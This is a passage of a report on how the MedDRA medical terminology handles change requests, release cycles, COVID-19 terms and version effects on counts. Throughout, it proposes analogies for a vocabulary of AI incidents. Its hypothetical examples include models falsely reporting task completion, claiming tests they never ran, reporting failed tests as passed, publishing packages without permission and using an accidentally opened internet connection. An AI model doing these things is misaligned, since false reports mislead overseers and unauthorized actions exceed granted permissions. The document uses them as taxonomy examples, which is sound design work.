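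Researchers can add definitions to MedDRA without rebuilding it. In *Automatic Generation of MedDRA terms Groupings using an Ontology*, Declerck, Bousquet and Jaulent added formal definitions to MedDRA and used them to group terms automatically. Their method found most of the terms in the standard handmade groups for important safety topics. This comparison treats the handmade groups as correct, so it can't reveal terms that both methods missed.

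### How grouping changes the signals

Prescrire's *MedDRA and pharmacovigilance* argues that MedDRA's complexity and the lack of good evaluations leave it open to manipulation, misinterpretation and bias. *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results* (Pearson, Hauben and colleagues, 2009) directly tested how the choice of level affects the search for new risks. The study analyzed reports the FDA received from 2001 to 2005 on 26 drugs, using three algorithms that look for events appearing with a drug in a disproportionate share of reports. It ran each algorithm with events defined as PTs, as HLTs and as SMQs.

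Pearson and colleagues then compared the resulting signals with a database of documented drug effects. They were most interested in effects that were missing from the American prescribing information when the drug was approved but had some support in published evidence. With all three algorithms, these effects made up the smallest share of signals at the PT level, a larger share at the HLT level and the largest with SMQs.

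This is good evidence that grouping can help, but the measure is a percentage of signals, so it doesn't show how many real risks each method missed. Signals from groups also take more work, because someone has to examine the individual PTs to find which event caused the signal. And because the study compared levels and SMQs, it didn't test whether the choice between primary and secondary SOCs affects detection.

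*Knowledge-based Graphical Method for Safety Signal Detection in Clinical Trials* (Vandenhende, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that groups PTs by meaning, regardless of class. The method uses software to represent each PT's meaning as a set of numbers, then groups PTs with similar numbers. In a trial of a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, it sorted 44 of the 72 reported PTs into seven groups. One group combined *Liver injury* with test results such as *Hepatic enzyme increased*, which the MSSO keeps in an unlinked class. All the terms in this group were more frequent with the treatment than with placebo.

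Software can bring together terms that MedDRA separates, but this result is weak evidence that doing so improves detection. Vandenhende and colleagues work for the company that makes the software. They tested it on only three trials, and researchers already knew that the gene therapy could affect the liver. They acknowledge that measuring any improvement will require more trials. The other 28 PTs in the muscular dystrophy trial did not fit any group, so a reviewer would still have to check them separately.

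The MSSO answers complaints about inconsistency by saying that a medical terminology, unlike a taxonomy, must be "balanced, pragmatic, reflect actual medical practice" and take account of how different cultures understand terms. This is a reasonable defense of many uneven groups. For instance, MedDRA groups ear, nose and throat procedures because one surgical specialty performs them, and a surgeon would expect to find them together. It is a weaker defense of the missing links to test results. A cardiologist looking for possible heart attacks would also want to see raised troponin results, but MedDRA's hierarchy doesn't group the two.

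## Versions 25.1 to 29.1: how change requests become releases

Users who can't find a term in MedDRA, or who disagree with a term's placement, have to send the MSSO a change request and wait for a new release. If the MSSO agrees, everyone gets the change. ICH's guidelines on choosing terms, which Sharma outlines, tell organizations not to alter the dictionary themselves and explain when to request a term. When organizations modified the older vocabularies, two organizations using the same dictionary could record the same event differently.

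### From request to decision

In September 2022 the MSSO added the LLT *COVID-19 rebound*, for patients whose symptoms return, or who test positive again, soon after they seemed to have recovered. According to ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022), it was one of 11 new terms related to COVID-19 in that release, and all 11 came from users' requests.

MedDRA subscribers can submit change requests through an online tool called WebCR. They can ask for a new term or for a change to an existing term, a translation or an SMQ. Sharma's slides from 2021 give a limit of 100 requests a month for each organization.

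The MSSO's medical officers then review the request with the help of an international panel. According to O'Hare and colleagues, they check whether the request is complete, medically accurate, and consistent with MedDRA's rules and internationally accepted medical standards.

Some requests clearly break a rule. Reviewers would have good reason to refuse a request for *Severe queasiness* under MedDRA's rule on severity. They would also refuse a bare abbreviation for a virus, because the MSSO's policy since version 12.1 has been to add such terms only with the word "test" or "infection". A new term that contains "aggravated" or "worsening" must have medical significance of its own.

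Other rules leave more room for judgment. The MSSO generally rejects abbreviations with several meanings, but MedDRA includes the LLT *CVA* for *Cerebrovascular accident* because that is the abbreviation's most common meaning worldwide.

The reviewers also decide where a new term belongs. *COVID-19 rebound* is an LLT under the PT *COVID-19*, so someone who suspects an antiviral makes rebound more likely has to look at the LLTs.

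The MSSO can approve a request, reject it or suspend it. While preparing version 25.1, it suspended two requests and put off deciding on them until after the release. Approved changes appear in weekly English-language supplemental files and in the online MedDRA browser. This gives companies time to prepare, but the changes become part of the dictionary only with the next release.

Users can also propose general improvements, which the MSSO calls proactivity requests. They email these to the MSSO's help desk with a justification, and the MSSO publishes a list of the requests and their status. A proposal to link test results to the diseases they may indicate would probably have to be a proactivity request, since it would affect thousands of terms. The MSSO had no open proactivity requests during its work on version 25.1 and implemented none. Some changes start inside the MSSO, as part of its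 own maintenance or its participation in special working groups.

### March and September releases

The MSSO releases the English version on 1 March and 1 September, and the translations in 23 languages follow two weeks later. It departed from this schedule in April 2020 to add terms for COVID-19.

The September release, whose number ends in .1, is simple and changes only LLTs and PTs. The March release, whose number ends in .0, is complex and can also change HLTs, HLGTs and SOCs.

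Changes to the upper levels affect far more reports than changes to LLTs. On average in version 25.1, a PT had between three and four LLTs, an HLT had about 22 PTs and an HLGT had about five HLTs. If the MSSO moves one LLT, only the reports coded to that term move with it, but if it moves an HLGT, the reports for more than 100 PTs may move. Companies use the upper-level groups in their tables and saved searches, so it makes sense to limit changes to them to one release a year.

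A simple release can still change the contents of the upper groups. Version 25.1 had the same 1,737 HLTs as version 25.0 but 282 more links between PTs and HLTs, because every new PT has to belong to at least one HLT. The groups keep their names and positions after a September release, but their totals may include terms that were not there before.

The MSSO may ask users to comment before it makes a major change to the hierarchy. *Preview of New MedDRA Hierarchy for Medication Errors* (Harrison, 2016), written by the MSSO's chief medical officer, describes one such case. In March 2015, version 18.0 had brought medication errors, misuse, off-label use and overdoses together in one SOC. But it kept errors and "product use issues" in separate groups, and many reports did not specify which of the two had happened.

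One of the problem terms was the PT *Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age*. A child may receive a drug for adults by mistake or because a doctor chose it deliberately. The PT covers both cases, but it was grouped with product use issues. The error group contained some terms that did not specify an error.

The MSSO discussed a new arrangement with the working group that writes the coding guidelines and with the MedDRA Expert Panel. It then posted the proposal for user comment from July to September 2016. Most of the feedback was favorable, and the MSSO scheduled the change for version 20.0 in March 2017. The new arrangement puts errors and unspecified issues in the same HLGT and divides them by the stage where the problem arose, such as prescribing, dispensing or administration. Deliberate misuse and off-label use have their own HLGT.

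The release came eight months after the posted proposal, and the new arrangement replaced one that was only two years old. Anyone who tracked these groups from 2014 to 2018 had to deal with two reorganizations. Consultation can bring out objections before a change takes effect, but some problems appear only when people use the groups to code real reports.

The maintainers of an AI vocabulary could likewise group terms by the stage of a task, such as planning, acting or reporting, instead of separating deception from error. The hypothetical term *False report of task completion* would then go under reporting.

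### Kinds of change

The table gives examples of changes at different levels. The two moves in version 20.0 are those that Harrison announced in her preview.

| Kind of change | Example | Release |
|---|---|---|
| New LLT | *COVID-19 rebound*, under the existing PT *COVID-19* | 25.1 (September 2022) |
| New PT | *COVID-19* | Extra release (April 2020) |
| New HLT | *Coronavirus infections* | Extra release (April 2020) |
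| PT moved to another HLT | *Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age*, from *Product use issues NEC* to *Product administration errors and issues* | 20.0 (March 2017) |
| PT moved to another SOC | *Wrong device dispensed*, from *Product issues* to the class that contains medication errors | 20.0 (March 2017) |
| New SOC | *Product issues* | 19.0 (2016) |

The MSSO can also promote an LLT to a PT or demote a PT to an LLT. If it promoted *Bruising of face*, an LLT under *Contusion*, reports of bruised faces would have their own row in a table of PTs and would no longer count toward *Contusion*. When a PT is demoted, it loses its row and its reports count toward another PT.

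Promotion would let the maintainers of an AI vocabulary wait to decide whether a new behavior needs its own PT. They could add *Unauthorized package publication* as an LLT and promote it if reports kept coming. If the behavior disappeared, the vocabulary would not be left with an unused PT.

Terms can also change from current to non-current, although none did in version 25.1. That version had 9,304 non-current LLTs, about 11% of the total. The MSSO keeps them all, so the dictionary grows even when terms go out of use.

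### Two releases in numbers

ICH published the figures for version 25.1. Those for version 29.0 come from RegIntelHub's *E2B(R3), DSUR (China), Pakistan RMP, MedDRA 29.0, IMDRF AE, Oman LSR*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on drug safety rules.

| | Version 25.1 (September 2022) | Version 29.0 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of release | Simple | Complex |
| Requests processed | 1,083 | 1,380 |
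| Approved | 871 (80%) | 1,042 (76%) |
| Not approved | 210 rejected, 2 suspended | 338 in all |
| New SOCs or HLGTs | None | None |
| Changes to HLTs | None | 1 added, 1 merged |
| PT changes in existing SMQs | 202 | 255 |
| New SMQs | None | None |

The complex release could have changed any of the three upper levels, but it only added one HLT and merged another. In both kinds of release, the MSSO does most of its work at the two lowest levels.

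Two releases are too few to show whether the MSSO has become stricter. A user whose request is rejected may still have had something to report. Kralova and colleagues found that coders often overlooked exact terms already in the dictionary, so some users probably request terms that exist under another name.

The number of approved requests doesn't measure how much the dictionary grew, because requests also cover moves and changes to SMQs. Version 25.1 had 871 approvals and gained 577 LLTs and a net 180 PTs.

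Version 29.1 was due on 1 September 2026. As a simple release, it could not alter the upper groups of version 29.0, so these should stay in place until March 2027.

### A 27th class for faulty products

MedDRA had 26 SOCs from its creation until version 19.0 in 2016. According to the blog epharmacovigilance, ICH's MedDRA Management Board endorsed a 27th, *Product issues*, for product quality, manufacturing, supply, counterfeit products and devices. The blog dates the update to 2 May 2016, which may be the day users switched versions, since the release itself normally comes out in March.

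Most of the terms for these problems had been in *General disorders and administration site conditions*, which also contains symptoms such as fever. A report of a broken syringe therefore counted toward the same total as a report of a sick patient. A separate class lets analysts search for product faults without going through symptoms, and it keeps them out of a count meant to describe patients.

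The MSSO built much of the new class from existing parts. It moved the device issues HLGT with all eight of its HLTs. For product quality, it moved five HLTs and seven individual PTs from the general class and added eight new HLTs. It also created 14 new PTs, six of them for devices. The resulting 21 HLTs in two HLGTs match ICH's listing for version 25.1, when the class was the primary SOC for 180 PTs.

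According to the blog, companies' periodic safety reports might show different totals for some classes, and companies might have to explain the change. For example, the total for *General disorders and administration site conditions* could appear to improve only because some terms had moved out of the class.

The boundary of the new class soon needed a correction. In Harrison's example, a pharmacist accidentally gives a patient the wrong size of syringe, and the patient uses it to inject insulin. Version 19.0 had *Wrong device dispensed* under *Product issues* but *Drug administered in wrong device* among the medication errors. The syringe itself is not defective, so the change planned for version 20.0 put both terms in the same class.

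An AI vocabulary might need a similar class for faults in a model's environment. If someone accidentally leaves a test environment open to the internet and an agent uses the connection, the report describes a faulty environment as well as the agent's conduct. Counting the fault as misbehavior too would make a developer's models look worse whenever its engineers made more mistakes, but leaving it out would hide a problem the developer could fix.

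MedDRA itself is unlikely to get a class for AI misbehavior. Its maintainers can widen its scope after consulting the Management Committee, and new topics then go through the usual change request process. But additions must be medical, health-related or regulatory concepts, so a term for an AI agent publishing a software package without permission would not normally qualify.

### Waiting times, workload and who submits requests

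The fixed calendar makes releases predictable but delays new terms. A request for an LLT that arrives just after the September release has to wait almost six months, even if the reviewers approve it the same week. A change to an HLT that misses the March release has to wait until the following March. Until then, coders have to use the closest existing term.

Each release also creates work for the MSSO's physicians, who review more than a thousand requests, and for companies, which have to check what has changed. OEC Solution's *Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance*, an undated vendor page, mentions concerns that frequent updates, and the recoding and reanalysis that follow, take up an overwhelming amount of resources. It gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of the size of the burden. Software suppliers also have to keep several versions available. The Oracle product that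 accepts version 29.0, for example, also accepts the six versions from 26.0 to 28.1.

The MSSO provides tools that reduce this work. Each release includes a report of all changes since the previous one, and an online tool compares any two versions. A separate report explains every request the MSSO considered, including those it rejected. Users can look up requests in WebCR as far back as version 5.1. Someone whose request is rejected can therefore read why, and others can check whether the MSSO has treated similar requests alike.

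Changes to MedDRA also depend on who submits requests. About 6,800 organizations in 127 countries subscribed at the end of 2020. Even if each of the 1,083 requests for version 25.1 had come from a different organization, five in six subscribers would have sent none. A single company using its full monthly allowance could submit 600 requests between two releases. The dictionary is therefore likely to become most detailed in areas where a few active users work. A problem that mainly affects patients in countries with few subscribers could go without a precise term for years.

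The MSSO has some protection against pressure from these users. Its medical officers review the requests, and the committee that oversees it includes both regulators and industry associations. Regulators, academics and healthcare providers have free access, so cost doesn't prevent them from submitting requests.

An AI vocabulary would need these protections even more, because a few developers have most of the detailed records of what their models did. They would know best which new terms were needed but would have a reason not to request terms that made their products look bad, so outside testers, customers and regulators would also need the right to submit requests. If a developer objected to a term such as *False report of task completion*, a published record of the decision would let readers see the objection and judge the maintainers' answer.

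## COVID-19: terms for a disease the dictionary did not contain

The MSSO released MedDRA version 23.0 on 1 March 2020 with no terms for COVID-19, and version 23.1 was not due until September. In the meantime the disease became a pandemic, and coders could not wait until September for terms to use in reports about patients with COVID-19.

### Seven weeks without a term

ICH first planned to stay close to the ordinary process. On 1 April it announced new terms that users could look up in the MSSO's online browser but would become official only in September. Mezher (2020), in *ICH*, a news report from the same day, gives the example of *SARS-CoV-2 test*, a PT for tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. It was to replace the LLT *Viral test*, which could mean a test for any virus. Until September, ICH wanted coders to keep using the general terms.

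ICH gave up this plan within three weeks. According to O'Hare and colleagues, on 19 April the MSSO released an updated version 23.0 with 68 new terms. They also mention an update on 10 April, but the file name of the ICH communication they cite is dated 1 April, so they probably mean the announcement that Mezher reported.

The date of 19 April fits the events around it. The MSSO held webinars about the update on 17 and 20 April. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, then gave advice on using the new terms in *How to capture ICSRs for COVID-19 treatments* (ICSRs are individual case safety reports). *UMC* (2020), a notice in the journal *Reactions Weekly*, dates this advice to 29 April.

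The change of plan made the new PTs and LLTs official four and a half months early. The new HLT, *Coronavirus infections*, may have become official almost a year early, since under the ordinary rules it would have waited for the next complex release, in March 2021.

The update also kept the number 23.0, so two different dictionaries had the same version number. If a regulator with the April files sent a report coded to *COVID-19* to a company with the March files, the company's software might not recognize the code, even though both were using version 23.0. An analyst working with data from that spring needs to know which edition of version 23.0 the coder used.

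### Where the new terms went

The MSSO placed all 68 terms in existing classes. It put the disease under *Infections and infestations*, in the new HLT *Coronavirus infections*. Most terms for diagnosing it went to *Investigations*. Terms for treatment and exposure went to *Surgical and medical procedures* and *Injury, poisoning and procedural complications*. In version 25.1, two and a half years later, *Coronavirus infections* was one of 150 HLTs in the infections class, and MedDRA still had 27 SOCs.

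COVID-19 was a new disease, but MedDRA already had places for viral infections, laboratory tests, exposures and treatments. Its classes describe broad kinds of event, so adding one for COVID-19 would have made little sense.

The drawback was that reports about COVID-19 ended up in several classes. Someone who looked only at *Infections and infestations* would find patients with the disease but miss most of the test results, which are in *Investigations*, a class with no links to the others. The MSSO therefore worked with international experts on an SMQ for COVID-19, which it released with version 23.1. Users can run a narrow search, which returns fewer irrelevant reports, or a broad one, which misses fewer relevant ones.

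EMA's *Detailed guidance on ICSRs in the context of COVID-19* (2022) passes on the MSSO's advice to apply this SMQ to medical histories, laboratory tests and the reasons for prescribing a drug, as well as to adverse events. Because the SMQ is specific to COVID-19, EMA also suggests combining it with others to find the disease's various effects on the body.

The pandemic was a fairly easy test of MedDRA's top level, since physicians already knew what kind of disease COVID-19 was. If the top classes of an AI vocabulary described what a behavior affected, such as a user's files or another company's systems, coders could place a behavior that nobody had explained yet. Classes named after the behaviors that developers worry about today would probably need revision more often.

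### From infection to vaccination

The MSSO went on adding terms for COVID-19 in the next six releases.

| Version | New COVID-19 terms | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 23.0 (March 2020) | 0 | – |
| 23.0, updated (April 2020) | 68 | Diagnosis, testing, exposure, prevention and treatment |
| 23.1 (September 2020) | 61 | Effects of COVID-19 |
| 24.0 (March 2021) | 26 | Monitoring and diagnosis, including infection before birth and post-acute COVID-19 syndrome |
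| 24.1 (September 2021) | 19 | Not specified |
| 25.0 (March 2022) | More than 50 | Vaccination |
| 25.1 (September 2022) | 11 | Rebound, vaccine failure and booster doses |
| 26.0 (March 2023) | 8 | Vaccine interactions and diagnosis |

In their text, O'Hare and colleagues give 68 terms for April 2020 and over 60 for version 23.1, and ICH gives 11 for version 25.1. The other numbers are less reliable because they come from a description of the paper's timeline, and the journal's publisher used AI to help generate that description.

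If the numbers are right, about half of the COVID-19 terms came in the first two batches. By version 25.1, MedDRA had added at least 235, roughly 0.3% of that version's LLTs, so a disease that infected more than 770 million people required only a small addition to the dictionary.

MedDRA's first COVID-19 terms covered the disease, exposure to the virus and test results. MedDRA added a term for lasting illness after the infection a year later, and the largest group of vaccination terms in March 2022.

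Before the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the MSSO reviewed the vaccine terms in MedDRA and asked regulators and companies in several countries to comment on its proposals. The September 2020 release came too early for the resulting terms, and the MSSO did not make a second exception to its release calendar. The terms appeared in version 24.0 in March 2021, after vaccination had begun in December 2020.

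Analysts could still use older terms to look for new side effects. Some people developed blood clots and a low platelet count after certain vaccines, a condition now called thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome. Analysts used the existing SMQ for embolic and thrombotic events to search for cases, which let them find the clots without a term for the syndrome.

Some of the vaccination terms made up for gaps in the report form. The standard format for electronic reports has no dedicated field for the number of a vaccine dose, so EMA recommends writing "Dose 1" or "Dose 2" in a free-text field. If a patient receives two different vaccines and only the second is suspected of causing the reaction, EMA also recommends adding the LLT *Revaccination with different COVID-19 vaccine* to the list of reactions. A report of one fever then has two entries under reactions, one for the fever and one for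 the vaccination schedule, so an analyst who counts every entry will overstate the number of adverse events.

Other terms needed a definition that the dictionary did not provide. EMA points out that there are several ways to define a vaccination failure, and it recommends adding the LLT *Vaccination failure* only if a report meets three conditions:

- The patient has symptoms.
- The illness began after the vaccine had had time to work.
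- A test for COVID-19 was positive.

Because protection fades, EMA tells coders not to use the term for vaccination failure once the patient is due for another dose under the national vaccination plan. Two countries with different booster schedules could therefore code the same illness differently, even if their coders are well trained and use the same version of MedDRA. A country's count of vaccination failures could also change when its government changes the schedule.

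### Cases that came before their term

Coders who received reports before 19 April had to use general MedDRA terms, some of which came fairly close, such as *Coronavirus test positive*. Its code is 10070255, while the code for *SARS-CoV-2 test negative* is 10084273. The codes are sequential, so the general term must be much older than the pandemic. It covers any coronavirus, including those that cause ordinary colds, so the code alone does not show that a patient had COVID-19.

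Once the specific terms existed, each organization could decide whether to recode its old reports. EMA took this rule from the MSSO's advice on good practice. Companies had to send EMA an amended report only if the new code significantly changed the medical evaluation of a case they had already submitted to EudraVigilance.

This was a reasonable way to limit the work during an emergency, but it made the early data uneven. Suppose two companies each have 20 COVID-19 reports from March 2020, all coded under general terms. If only the first company recodes them, a search for *COVID-19* will find 20 early cases there and none at the second. The same search in EudraVigilance may find none from either company, because the first had no duty to send amended reports if the medical evaluation stayed the same.

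To find the early cases, an analyst also has to search the general terms. Those terms can return reports from earlier years about other coronaviruses, so the search needs a start date. O'Hare and colleagues say the MSSO advised users of the COVID-19 SMQ to choose their date range carefully, and they note that the virus emerged in late 2019.

Researchers who study reports to the FDA have set different date limits. *Development of a Network-Based Signal Detection Tool* selected reports of events dated January to September 2020, and used the date of the first report if the event had no date. *Drug-induced liver injury following the use of tocilizumab or sarilumab*, a study of two drugs in patients with COVID-19, started with more than 17 million reports from 2004 to 2021. The new terms appeared in the second quarter of 2020, and the study took COVID-19 cases only from that quarter onward. This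 avoids the period when cases were coded under general terms, but excludes any relevant reports from January to March 2020.

A limit on event dates can't fully separate the old coding from the new. A patient who fell ill in March 2020 might not have reported it until June, when the coder could choose *COVID-19*. Another organization might have coded a similar case in March, before that term was available, and never recoded it. An AI vocabulary could reduce this problem if every coded report included the event date, the coding date and the edition of the vocabulary.

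Other parts of a report can help when the code is too general. UMC's most important advice was to use the COVID-19 terms to record why the patient took the suspected drug. If a patient developed a rash after taking a drug for COVID-19, the reaction is still coded as *Rash*, and only the reason for treatment connects the report to the pandemic. UMC also asked for test results, medical history and a written narrative, which a later coder would need to recognize an early case.

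Adding more exact terms can also change the counts of older ones. EMA recommends *COVID-19 aggravated* if a drug seems to have made a patient's COVID-19 worse. If neither this term nor *COVID-19 pneumonia aggravated* is precise enough, the coder should enter two terms, the most precise one for COVID-19 and the general *Condition aggravated*. When the MSSO adds an exact term for such a case, coders can stop using the pair, and the count of *Condition aggravated* may fall even if just as many patients get worse.

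### Uneven uptake

O'Hare and colleagues describe two main difficulties with the emergency release. The MSSO had to work out which parts of a six-month cycle it could compress into a few days without weakening its quality checks. It also had to coordinate with regulators whose timetables, approval procedures and readiness differed. Some national authorities and users were late to adopt the new terms.

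Communication was another weakness. More than 1,100 people attended the two webinars in April. Swissmedic's *Virtual meetings instead of ICH meetings in Vancouver during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) says more than 6,200 organizations were using MedDRA at the time. Even if every participant had come from a different organization, the webinars would have reached fewer than one in five of them. O'Hare and colleagues want the MSSO to make more use of services such as WhatsApp and WeChat in future emergencies, especially for regions that its usual channels don't reach reliably. The MSSO has expanded its internal procedures to cover emergency releases.

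O'Hare and colleagues, all MSSO staff, write that users received the update well, but they cite no survey. They also don't name the countries that were late, say how long the delays lasted, or report whether the MSSO later had to correct any of the 68 terms. Their account therefore doesn't show whether the uneven uptake left large gaps in the data.

In *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation*, Younus and van Hunsel (2026), of the Iraqi and Dutch drug safety centers, call the six-month cycle incompatible with the emergency and describe the differences between regulators as a "meaningful constraint" on how quickly users adopted the new terms. But they base this on the MSSO's paper, which Younus edited for the journal, so it is not an independent assessment.

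The tables that match MedDRA terms with SNOMED CT terms also needed changes. A first trial version came out in the same month as the emergency release. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package Release Notes* (2021), the organizations behind the tables then had to add COVID-19 content that regulators had identified.

New terms are also of limited use if nobody has time to send or process reports. Younus and van Hunsel summarize the experience of the Dutch center, where van Hunsel works. The center processed more than 233,000 reports about COVID-19 vaccines, many from vaccinated people themselves. This was about eight times its normal yearly intake and too many for its staff to process by hand. It received only 265 reports about treatments for COVID-19, probably because doctors and nurses were too busy to write them. A low count under a treatment term is therefore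 weak evidence of how safe the treatment was.

Even when analysts had enough reports, they lacked reliable estimates of how often a condition occurs without the vaccine, which they need to judge whether the vaccine causes it. Younus and van Hunsel report that estimates of these background rates varied up to sixfold between databases for the same condition. For new conditions such as thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, the estimates were inconsistent, late or missing.

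## Counting the same event across versions

The COVID-19 terms described a new disease, but most of MedDRA's changes concern events that people have reported for years. These changes can alter a table even when the reports behind it stay the same.

### One set of reports, two tables

Harrison's preview of version 20.0 shows the PT *Wrong device dispensed* moving from *Product issues* to the class that contains medication errors. Another PT, *Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age*, moves from one HLGT to another within that class.

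Suppose a company has 40 stored reports with one term each: 12 with *Device failure*, 8 with *Wrong device dispensed*, 5 with *Drug administered in wrong device* and 15 with *Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age*. The numbers are invented, but the groups come from MedDRA.

| HLGT | SOC | Version 19.0 | Version 20.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Device issues* | *Product issues* | 20 | 12 |
| *Medication errors* | Class with medication errors | 5 | – |
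| *Product use issues* | Class with medication errors | 15 | – |
| *Medication errors and other product use errors and issues* | Class with medication errors | – | 28 |
| Total | | 40 | 40 |

Each of the four PTs has the same count in both versions, but *Product issues* falls by 40%, from 20 to 12, and the other class rises by 40%, from 20 to 28. The group for medication errors grows from 5 reports to 28. Of the 23 additional reports, 8 come from *Product issues* and 15 from a neighboring group in the same class, so someone who compares only class totals will see less than half of the change.

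The company can fix the comparison by applying version 20.0's links to its older reports, so that both years use the same groups. This works because the MSSO moved whole terms, so all reports with a given term move to the same group.

Readers who have only the published tables may not be able to do this, because one report can have several terms. In Harrison's example of the wrong syringe, the coder assigns both *Wrong device dispensed* and *Drug administered in wrong device*. If a table counts reports rather than terms, this report appears in two classes under version 19.0 and one under version 20.0, so adding the old class totals would count it twice.

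Class totals can also change even when no term enters or leaves a class. ICH says users can look up changes of primary SOC for each release. If the MSSO swaps a PT's primary and secondary classes, a search that includes secondary terms will still find the same reports in both classes, but a table of primary SOCs will count them in a different row.

### Four kinds of change

The effect on a yearly count depends on what the MSSO changed.

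| Change | Example | Count of the PT | Counts of higher groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synonym or narrower wording | LLT *Vaccination booster dose*, under the PT *Immunisation* | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Move to another parent | PT *Wrong device dispensed*, to another class | The same | One group loses the reports and another gains them |
| Split of a broad term | *Bruising of face*, if the MSSO promoted it from an LLT under *Contusion* to a PT | *Contusion* falls and the new PT starts | The same if both PTs are in the same group |
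| New concept | PT *COVID-19* | Starts from zero | Rise as reports arrive |

If the MSSO moves an LLT to another PT, the reports coded to that LLT move from the old PT's count to the new one's.

Adding an LLT leaves the PT count unchanged only if coders previously chose another LLT under the same PT. Before *COVID-19 rebound* existed, one coder might have chosen the LLT *COVID-19* for a returning infection, and another might have chosen *Condition aggravated*. With the new term, the first coder's reports stay under the PT *COVID-19*, but the second coder's reports move there from another PT, so the count rises even though patients relapse no more often.

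When a vocabulary adds a new concept, a count of zero for earlier years may or may not be correct. Zero is correct for COVID-19 in 2015, because no patient had it. But many patients once diagnosed with "non-A-non-B hepatitis" may have had what is now called hepatitis C, so a count of zero for hepatitis C in 1980 would be wrong. In *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998), Cimino warns against simply renaming the old term, because someone who received that diagnosis in 1980 did not necessarily have hepatitis C. Counting every patient with the old diagnosis would therefore also be wrong.

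### When the old codes are enough

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many of last year's reports belong under a PT in the new version. If each old LLT falls wholly inside one new PT, the stored codes are enough. The analyst looks up the new PT for each LLT and adds up the reports.

If a new distinction divides an old LLT, some of the reports coded to it belong under one PT and some under another, and the code does not show which. For example, the retired LLT *HBV* can mean either an infection or a test. Only the verbatim can show which PT is correct for such a report. If nobody kept the verbatim, or if it is too vague, the counts for either PT can't be compared across the version change.

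The analyst can still bound the true count. If A reports have LLTs that fall wholly inside the new PT and S reports have LLTs that fall partly inside it, the true count is between A and A + S. If S is small compared with the year-to-year change, the analyst may not need to read any verbatims.

Merging groups never creates this problem, because every term in the old groups belongs in the combined one. The MSSO gained this advantage in version 20.0 by putting errors and unspecified issues in the same group. If it had instead split *Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age* into mistakes and deliberate choices, someone would have had to reread every old report of a child who received an adult's medicine.

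The condition has to hold for the reports coders actually filed under a term, which can differ from what its name suggests. Likewise, a new LLT should draw reports only from LLTs that now belong to the same PT. The second coder's use of *Condition aggravated* breaks this rule, and no one could detect that from MedDRA's files.

### A 60/40 split under three policies

The hypothetical AI term *False report of task completion* shows what the condition means for a series of counts. Suppose developers send in 100 reports under this PT every year for four years. Each year, in 60 of the reports, a model claimed to have done something it never did, and in the other 40, it did the work but described a failure as a success.

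In the first two years, the PT has three LLTs:

- *Claimed to have run tests that it did not run*, with 45 reports a year
- *Reported failed tests as passed*, with 25 reports a year
- *False report of task completion*, the LLT with the same name as the PT, with 30 reports a year, 15 of each kind

At the start of the third year, the maintainers add the PTs *Step claimed but not performed* and *Failed step reported as successful*. They move the first LLT to the first new PT and the second LLT to the second. The general LLT stays where it is because some of its reports belong under each new PT. From then on, every new report has enough detail for coders to choose one of the new PTs.

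| Policy | PT | Years 1 and 2, each | Years 3 and 4, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | *False report of task completion* | 100 | 100 |
| Regroup by LLT | *Step claimed but not performed* | 45 | 60 |
| | *Failed step reported as successful* | 25 | 40 |
| | *False report of task completion* | 30 | 0 |
| Recode from verbatims | *Step claimed but not performed* | 60 | 60 |
| | *Failed step reported as successful* | 40 | 40 |
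| | *False report of task completion* | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the old version gives a correct total but doesn't separate the two kinds of false report. Regrouping by LLT takes almost no work, but it makes unperformed steps appear to rise by a third and misreported failures by 60%, although neither changed.

Regrouping can reverse an apparent trend. If the real mix in the third year were 50 of each kind, unperformed steps would have fallen from 60 to 50, but the regrouped counts would rise from 45 to 50.

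The maintainers might prefer to place the general LLT under *Step claimed but not performed* so that the old PT disappears. The first two years would then each show 75 unperformed steps and 25 misreported failures, and unperformed steps would appear to fall by 20% in the third year. Either choice gives a misleading series. It is more reliable to report a range for each of the first two years, with 45 to 75 unperformed steps and 25 to 55 misreported failures.

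Recoding gives the right answer, and the condition reduces the work because only the 30 reports a year under the general LLT need a second reading. The coders read 60 reports instead of 200. If the verbatims are missing for 10 of the 30, 5 of each kind, the count for each early year is 55 unperformed steps, 35 misreported failures and 10 reports that nobody can classify. The range for unperformed steps then narrows to 55 to 65.

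An HLT that contained all three PTs would have 100 reports each year under any policy. The maintainers could publish this total as the long series and start the two detailed series in the third year. Readers would get a reliable trend for false reports as a whole and wouldn't mistake a change in the vocabulary for a change in the models.

### What companies and regulators do

ICH gives MedDRA users two guidance documents called *Points to Consider*, one on coding data and the other on retrieving and presenting it (Gaffney, 2012, *ICH Releases Updated MedDRA Guidance*). *Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance*, a good-practice chapter that the Society for Clinical Data Management last revised in 2009, gives more practical advice. It recommends that organizations store every version they have used and name the version in every study report. Citing MSSO recommendations from 2000,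 it also advises them to assess how each new version affects terms they have already coded and to set criteria for recoding.

In clinical trials, the simplest approach is to choose one version for the study and keep it. Precision for Medicine's *There is a right time and wrong time to up-version*, a blog post from a firm that runs trials for drug companies, warns that upgrading and recoding mid-study can be expensive. Some of the firm's clients upgrade anyway. They may want the final report to use a version that was current within six months of closing the trial's database, or they may have a policy of upgrading every year.

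Freezing the version protects comparisons within one trial but causes problems when a company combines several. Trials that began in 2019 and 2024 may have coded the same event differently. The good-practice chapter therefore asks companies to be able to recode studies to a single version, not necessarily the latest, for a joint analysis. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* converted the different event codes used in trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, to one vocabulary based on MedDRA. The paper's count of 77,248 LLTs is lower than the total in version 24.0, so the project must have used an earlier version.

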